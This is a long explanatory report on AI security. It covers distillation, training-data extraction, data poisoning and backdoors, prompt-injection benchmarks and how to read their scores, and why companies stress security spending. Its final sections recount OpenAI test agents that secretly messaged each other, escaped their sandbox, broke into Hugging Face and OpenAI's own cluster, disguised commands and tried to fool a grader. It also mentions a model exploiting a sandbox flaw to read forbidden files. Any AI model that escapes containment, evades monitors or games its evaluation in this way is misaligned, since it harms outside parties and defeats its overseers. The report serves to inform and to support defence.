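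In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. According to the agencies, the six had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

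The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not appear until August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

They recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, and share what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that they are less useful for training. This could hurt honest customers, who may never find out that they are getting slightly worse answers, whereas customers who are wrongly banned know about it and can appeal.

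Chinese officials had already responded to such complaints at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations.

The officials are right about the technique, which both Anthropic and the US agencies call legitimate. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. But the officials' reply does not address the fraudulent accounts or the evasion of regional restrictions. Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with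 Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data also played a part. AsiaOne adds that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

### Getting training data back out

A model can memorise parts of its training text, and an outsider may be able to make it repeat them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked the model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions it often began to produce other text, most of it nonsense but some copied from its training data.

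To recognise the copies, the team compared the output with nine terabytes of text from the web and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. They had found that newly written news articles never matched older text by chance for more than 25 tokens, and doubled that to be safe. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, and they estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte of text. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

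An older attack had made the same model look safe, because only 0.02% of its output came from copied passages. Training the model to behave as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. Their newer attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

Later research has concentrated on books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after a jailbreak that took 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings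 for each model, so these figures cannot be used to rank the companies. Most of their experiments, on eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

They notified the companies in September 2025. By the end of November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app, but in December the method still worked on some of the systems.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of a book. The researchers trained three models further on novels, then gave each model plot summaries of other books and collected 100 answers per excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that their measure of reproduction is invalid because it counts any match of five words. The 100 answers together contain about 100 times as much text as the book, so common phrases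 will match by chance, and the summaries may give away some of the wording.

Cooper also worked on the studies by Nasr and Ahmed, which used stricter measures, and so has a stake in the dispute. The objection is still sound, because the researchers did not run the comparison that would show how many matches occur by chance. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction.

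### Planting documents in the training data

Companies train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, someone publishes text designed to make models trained on it misbehave. The text may create a backdoor, which is misbehavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain that phrase.

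Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

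The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Publishing 250 web pages is easy, but a real attacker would also have to get them past the company's selection and filtering, which the experiment bypassed by putting the documents straight into the training data.

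The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first stage of training. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model obey harmful requests, often become measurable only after further training. This choice limits how far the result applies to ChatGPT or Claude. Gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice and report, and a model may need more examples to learn subtle, dangerous behavior. The models were also small by commercial standards and did not go through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

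In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a harmful backdoor. They added poisoned examples to the later training of two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that the models would answer forbidden requests containing the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. But an attacker can't insert examples at that stage just by publishing a web page. They would need access to data the company collects itself, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor, and the researchers note that few people have studied how feasible this is.

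### Which threats are real and whom they would hurt

The threats with the most evidence are not the ones that would do the most harm. In the table, 1 marks the strongest evidence or the greatest possible harm to ordinary people. The harm column is a judgement of how much harm a successful attack would do, regardless of how likely such an attack is.

| Threat | Evidence that it has happened | Possible harm to ordinary people |
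|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 1: campaigns that Anthropic and US agencies describe | 4: the company bears most of the loss |
| Theft of weights | 2: one or two leaks, of models already shared with outsiders | 1: criminals or hostile states get a strong model without safeguards |
| Extraction of training data | 3: researchers have done it to commercial products | 3: exposure of personal details, and lost sales for authors |
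| Poisoning | 4: controlled experiments | 2: a hidden fault in a product that people trust |

A thief who takes only the weights gets no passwords, mailboxes or stored conversations, so the product's users are no worse off than anyone else. The danger lies in what the thief can do with the model, which is greatest when the model is new. If open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, as the AI Security Institute estimated, a stolen copy gives criminals an advantage for less than a year.

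Poisoning could harm users more directly. An attacker who had planted a harmful backdoor might put its trigger on a web page and wait for assistants to read it, which would make the backdoor a form of prompt injection. Extraction affects people whose details were in the training data, whether or not they use the product. A private conversation could be exposed this way only if the company had trained the model on it.

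## Testing the defences and reading the scores

Anyone with an account can attack a generative AI product, though outsiders cannot check how well the company guards its model weights. Companies also attack their own products or invite others to do so, which is called red teaming. They publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. In results from 2026, one OpenAI model resisted 99.99% of attacks, while 31.5% of attacks succeeded against one of Anthropic's. The tests differ so much that these figures are almost no help in deciding which model is safer.

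### Who does the attacking

A company's own red team knows how the product works and can attack it before release, but the work is slow. OpenAI writes that the time people need to design and run red-team exercises limits how quickly it can build a safeguard against a new weakness.

Automated attackers such as GPT-Red are faster. To test whether GPT-Red's training had made it a better attacker, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5, an ordinary model told to act as an attacker. Each attacked the coding agent Codex in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. It also practised on a simulation before attacking the vending machine in OpenAI's office.

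However, someone has to decide which text an automated attacker may alter and what counts as success. GPT-Red searches for text that deceives a model, so it probably would not have found the fault in ChatGPT's mathematics library that Parameter exploited.

Public contests bring in people with other ideas. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave, in 50-minute sessions. More recent contests target agents. In one run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Participants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped write the paper.

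The same attacks in a contest can produce very different figures. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports a 100% attack success rate from earlier contests on Gray Swan's platform, but also one rule violation for every 25 chats (4%). The first figure presumably means that every agent eventually failed against at least one attack, and the second is closer to an attacker's chance of success in a single chat.

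Outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, don't sell the product, so they have less reason to want a good score. They may also notice things that nobody set out to measure. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the company's Mythos 5.1 model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Outside testers often depend on the company for early access, though, and may have only a short time to test before release.

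### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI, for example, paid Parameter $5,000. The main programmes readily pay for conventional software faults but differ on whether it counts as a flaw when someone tricks the model.

OpenAI's security programme, which opened in April 2023, covered faults such as exposed accounts but excluded anything a user could get the model to say. In March 2026 OpenAI added a safety programme that covers prompt injections if they hijack another person's agent at least half the time, but not ordinary jailbreaks. Google's programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for reports of attacks that make a product take unauthorised actions or leak private data. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and offensive answers through the product's feedback button instead.

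Anthropic has paid for some of what the others exclude, including the universal jailbreaks that its HackerOne participants looked for. It also ran a live bounty on prompt injection for earlier models, and was still setting one up for Claude Opus 5 when that model came out in July 2026.

These bug bounties exclude jailbreaks because engineers can't patch every rewording of a forbidden request the way they can close a hole in a login system. A company's count of paid reports is therefore a poor measure of how easily people can jailbreak its model.

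### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan and its partners turned the contest into a benchmark that companies can run on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes 28 new scenarios involving programming, operating a computer and using other tools. In each one, the agent reads text containing instructions to do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, deleting files or transferring money. The benchmark uses 1,130 of the participants' attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

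The score is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results from July 2026 for 15 attempts:

| Model | Maker | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
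| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

Anthropic published this comparison and its own models did best, which is a reason for caution. But it tested its own models without additional safeguards, while its competitors' public services may have included some, which would favour the competitors. Anthropic also warns against comparing the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the others, because that model was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks.

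OpenAI's own figures support a high rate for Sol. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test on a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, which included some from April. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Astra clearly improves on Sol, but its 8.5% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Sol's score was seven points worse on the larger set.

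Neither comparison covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which came out later and may be less robust than their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted what the two GPT-6.2 models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He believes this only partly solved the problem. Jailbreaks differ from hidden instructions, but the example shows that a newer model can be weaker in some respects.

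### Why 15 attempts are not 15 times as dangerous

If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Multiplying it by itself k times gives the chance that they all fail. For Opus 5, with p = 0.002 and k = 15, the formula gives 3.0%. For Sol, with p = 0.031, it gives 37.6%. The measured rates were lower, and other tests show the same pattern:

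| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, the same test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's browser test | 31.5% | 10 | 97.7% | 62.8% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

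The formula overestimates because the scenarios are not equally hard. Suppose that attacks on Sol always fail in 22 of the 28 scenarios, and that each attempt in the other six has a 14.5% chance of success. The average for one attempt is then 3.1%, as measured. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed in about 90% of the six weak scenarios and none of the others, for an average of 19.4%, close to the measured 20.0%. With unlimited attempts, the average could not exceed 21.4%, whereas the formula gives 96% after 100 attempts.

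These numbers are invented, and other patterns would also fit Sol's results. In general, if scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average over n scenarios is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

When the rates differ, this is always lower than what the simple formula gives for the average rate. Attempts within a scenario may also resemble each other, so if one fails, the next is likely to fail for the same reason. This lowers the measured rate further.

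In Anthropic's browser test, successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48 out of 1,290. All the successful attempts were in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where the success rate was about 43%. The low average therefore understates the risk to someone whose everyday work resembles one of those 11 scenarios.

The formula can also underestimate the risk because it treats each attempt as independent. An attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt may be more likely to succeed within 15 tries than the formula predicts.

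### The same model in different settings

Anthropic publishes separate results for different uses of its models. The table shows the share of successful attempts and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In every case the models could reason before acting.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
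|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer, 200 attempts | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing, 10 attempts | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

In the first two rows, the safeguards are probes that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions. In the browser test, Anthropic used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

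The 31.5% for Opus 4.8, which attracted attention when Anthropic first published it in May, is the share of attempts that succeeded. Attackers succeeded at least once in 63% of scenarios. VentureBeat reported that safeguards cut the rate per attempt to 0.5%. The July figure was 0.08%, possibly because that test used auto mode, Anthropic's strongest protection. Neither rate without safeguards describes what customers faced, because Claude Cowork, the product used in the July test, always runs with at least the probes.

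A model that resists attacks in one setting may be vulnerable in another. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% rate only to 57.1%.

Reasoning before acting can make a model more or less resistant to attack. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better in the programming test but worse in the browser test. The most capable model isn't always the safest either. Without safeguards, attacks in the browser test succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 but only 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

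OpenAI's results depend heavily on where the attack comes from. In its system cards, OpenAI also counts direct attacks by the user as prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rate, 75 times as high, is the one that matters to someone whose assistant reads email from strangers. TechRepublic points out that these percentages are not the probability of a break-in at a real customer. That also depends on how many hostile texts the assistant comes across and what it has permission to do.

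The two other GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect test, with rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark the order was reversed, and Luna was by far the weakest. This may be because OpenAI's test used attacks from GPT-Red, which had supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, while Gray Swan's attacks came from human contestants. Neither test alone is a reliable basis for ranking the three models.

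### When the attacker moves second

Attackers normally look for a way around a defence after a company chooses it, but a test that uses old attacks leaves out this step. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) included it by searching for attacks on each of 12 published defences, using models' internal calculations, reinforcement learning, random variation and human ingenuity. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but in this study most failed more than 90% of the time.

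This result is also a reason to be careful with the Gray Swan scores. The benchmark uses strong attacks, but they were not written for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. A score of 2.0% therefore measures resistance to those existing attacks, and a determined new attacker might succeed more often.

Anthropic cites the study in its system card and also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. In the programming test, Shade practised on earlier models before attacking the newest ones, so part of Opus 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 could come from facing attacks designed for other models. But when Shade practised directly on the computer-use test, its success rate against Opus 5 was also about one-thirteenth of its rate against Opus 4.8, so the improvement is probably real.

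Anthropic argues that these tests are harder on the assistant than real attacks, because a criminal doesn't know exactly how the target uses the assistant and risks detection with every attempt. This is true when the criminal attacks a stranger's mailbox, but not when he practises on his own account.

A score of 0% does not prove that attacks never succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the 0% in the browser test. If the true success rate were p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. The 1,290 failed attempts are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.23%. Attempts in the same scenario are related, so counting the 129 scenarios instead is more cautious. This gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the share of such scenarios that an attacker could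 break within ten attempts.

This calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, but it describes environments that already contain the attacks, so it is unclear whether anyone tailored the attacks to auto mode. In another case, a commissioned test found an attack success rate of 0%, but a later attempt aimed at the same product succeeded.

Willison (2026) drew a similar conclusion from a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. He thinks training against injections makes attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

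### What the companies publish

Of the four companies, Anthropic gives the most detailed breakdown of its recent figures, with separate results for each setting, for one attempt and for many, and with and without safeguards. It also reports some poor results for its flagship models, such as the 29.7% for Mythos 5. When its models began to score almost perfectly on an older Gray Swan benchmark, it replaced that benchmark with a harder one.

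OpenAI has begun to publish more about prompt injection. VentureBeat found that the system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had a single section on it, which covered known attacks against connectors. By September OpenAI had dropped that test as too easy, and its GPT-6 Astra card included results from GPT-Red and from Gray Swan. But the card gives an overall average for indirect attacks and doesn't compare the model with and without the product's safeguards, so customers can't see how much protection those safeguards add.

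OpenAI reports the share of attacks that a model resists, while Anthropic reports the share that succeed. OpenAI's measure makes large changes look small. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is less than four percentage points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction.

That 0.21% doesn't predict Astra's result in other tests. The formula for repeated attempts converts it to about 3.1% for 15 attempts, and the formula usually overestimates. Gray Swan's attackers still succeeded 8.5% of the time, so their attacks were probably harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own.

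Results can also differ between models with similar names. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but failed against 2.87% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for Astra, indirect attacks were almost 14 times as likely to succeed against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra. A user therefore needs to know which model a product runs.

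Google has been unusually open about how defences fail. In the study by Shi and colleagues, attackers adapted to eight defences and succeeded against Google's own hardened model. But the study covers Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, which are now several generations old, so it provides little evidence about Gemini 4.

Meta staff helped write the Gray Swan contest paper, but the 16.5% figure for Muse Spark comes from a competitor's system card. It is also a poor estimate of the risk to someone who shops with Muse, because it measures the model in Gray Swan's scenarios, and the Muse agent adds approval prompts and other safeguards.

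### Questions to ask about a score

A reader can interpret most published scores by asking which product was tested, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker adapted to the defence, and who ran the test. The answers for four of the scores above show how differently the percentages were measured.

| Score | Product or setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Who ran it? |
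|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of attacks succeeded, Opus 5 | Browser agent in Claude Cowork | Auto mode | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Unclear | Anthropic |
| 0.05% succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks in OpenAI's test environments | Not stated | Average over single attempts | Yes, but OpenAI had trained Sol on the same attacker's work | OpenAI |
| 20.0% succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol | Programming, computer use and other tools | Whatever the public service had | 15 | No, the attacks came from a contest | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacks |
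| 8.5% succeeded, GPT-6 Astra | Programming, computer use and other tools | On | 15 | No, the attacks came from contests | Gray Swan, with OpenAI |

For someone who wants an assistant to handle their email, the most useful score would come from an outside tester who attacked that product through incoming messages, with its normal safeguards on, and had weeks to adapt. None of the four scores comes from such a test. Opus 5's 0% comes closest in one respect, because Anthropic tested the model inside a real product with its safeguards running. The advantage of the Gray Swan scores is that people outside the companies wrote the attacks.

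## Why companies put security spending at the centre of their safety programmes

When AI companies describe their safety programmes to the public, they often cite their investment rather than attack success rates, which measure how well a defence works. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had "invested heavily in keeping connected data secure", meaning the mail and files that people link to ChatGPT, but it did not say how much it had invested.

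### What the companies have promised

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to Ee and O'Brien, the announcement called safety, security and trust "three principles that must be fundamental to the future of AI". Under security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats, according to a summary by the professional network TAG Alliances. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws.

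A company could keep the first of these promises by spending money, even if the weights became no harder to steal. The pledges also used "security" broadly. As part of their safety commitments, the companies promised "security testing" for biological dangers as well as hacking before release.

Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023) pointed out that the companies' voluntary commitments did not name an auditor or explain who would hold the companies to account. James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was more positive. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he called the pledges a valuable first step that had to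 lead to binding rules.

Google had introduced its Secure AI Framework a month earlier. The framework advises organisations to extend their existing security to AI systems, watch for attacks on them, automate defences and apply the same controls across products. It is general guidance, so it sets no budget and no standard that an outsider could test Google against.

Later frameworks are more specific because they tie security to what a model can do. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level of protection for the weights, based on RAND's levels, for each dangerous ability a model might acquire. It adds that one company's precautions may do little for society unless other developers take similar ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also calls for more security as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it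 announced stricter controls against weight theft, including limits on outgoing data. The controls were meant mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without a state's resources.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model rated "Critical", such as GPT-6 Astra, during development as well as before release. The framework gives security a prominent place but does not specify what share of a safety budget it receives.

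### Other safeguards depend on security

From an engineering standpoint, companies prioritise security because most other safeguards fail if someone steals the model's weights or hijacks the assistant. The need for security also grows as models improve. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models raised their scores on a set of hacking exercises from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it is responding with a combination of access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and programmes to detect disloyal insiders.

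This explanation is sound, but companies have not fully acted on it. A company that followed it consistently would guard a dangerous experimental model at least as closely as a public one, but until July 2026, OpenAI ran some of its most hazardous internal tests without the safeguards that protected its public products.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their makers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Companies can help show that they comply by signing a more detailed code of practice, which requires them to specify which attackers their security should stop and to report a serious cybersecurity breach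 within five days of learning about it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights, and to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most of the incidents in the law's definition involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that injures nobody might not count. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

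In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's main policy. The new framework explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and that some internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

The companies made their promises in 2023, before either law existed, so legal duties cannot be the reason for them. Those duties are the reason companies now publish detailed frameworks and update them. Neither law sets a minimum budget, so a company cannot comply just by spending a certain amount.

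### Customers, trade secrets and appearances

Companies also need security to sell their products. OpenAI says AI products can be more helpful when people connect them to their apps, but few businesses would connect their email to an assistant they believed was unsafe. OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to large organisations almost four months before it began offering it to personal accounts.

This motive is probably weaker for consumer products. A corporate customer can demand security documents and decline to buy, while a person who wants help with shopping mostly has to trust the brand. Very few of the millions of people who signed up for Meta's Muse agent can have examined its security.

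Security also protects trade secrets. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to treat model weights as "core intellectual property". The wording of the pledge suggests a commercial motive. Ee and O'Brien note that it allows only intentional release of the weights but gives no guidance on how a company should decide to release them. Meta was already giving some of its weights away. If the main worry had been criminal use of the weights, the pledge would have needed to address deliberate release as well as theft.

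A company and the public both want to stop spies from copying a new model. Their interests diverge when something has gone wrong, because the company may want to withhold details that outsiders need to judge its work.

Companies talk about security spending partly because it is easier to show than safety, since nobody can prove that a product will never fail. But if they mainly wanted to impress people with their budgets, they would publish them, and few do. They usually publish lists of security measures, which are easier to produce than evidence that the measures work.

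High compliance costs can help rich companies. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that some experts and smaller rivals feared regulation would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft because newcomers could not afford to comply.

Of the five explanations, the engineering one and the protection of trade secrets best explain why companies guard their model weights. Customers' expectations matter more for connectors, and the law mostly explains why companies publish security frameworks. The wish to look responsible probably affects how companies describe their security measures, but it would not by itself lead a company to stop training its best model for two weeks.

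### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Although no person had told them to, they found ways to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

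According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other public models, datasets or applications. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show how long the warning signs had been there.

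| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | One OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| July 4 to 8 | Overloaded an internal server, which failed | The security team repaired the server, unaware of how much the messages mattered, and tests resumed |
| July 10 to 13 | Used leaked passwords and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on these tests |
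| July 13 to 19 | Broke into OpenAI's research network | Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and an alert at OpenAI went off on July 19 |
| July 20 to 21 | | OpenAI linked the events, contacted Hugging Face and announced its responsibility |

The alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

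It also admits that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests. It had switched off the classifiers to measure the models' full hacking ability, which is reasonable. But that doesn't explain the missing monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and can raise an alarm without limiting what the model does.

After the incident, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. It says that its monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim refers to the August version of the system, which OpenAI had improved using lessons from the incident that it would not have had in July. In September OpenAI went further and wrote that the safeguards on its public products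 at the time would have prevented the incident.

The agents gained nothing from the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating. They kept looking for a way to fool the grading system because they believed it would also check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this.

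### Six days of outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

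In the first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. After investigating, METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the grading worked. Keeping answer keys away from agents would therefore not have removed their main reason for breaking in, but giving them an acceptable way to report an impossible task might have.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. The terms of its access, which it published, limit what the report can establish. The investigation covered the days around the attack, but not the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report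 notes it.

The amount of material was another difficulty. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though those agents often made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised commands, always on a small scale.

METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings. Still, an aviation accident investigator does not need the airline's permission to publish. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. These could take weeks or months.

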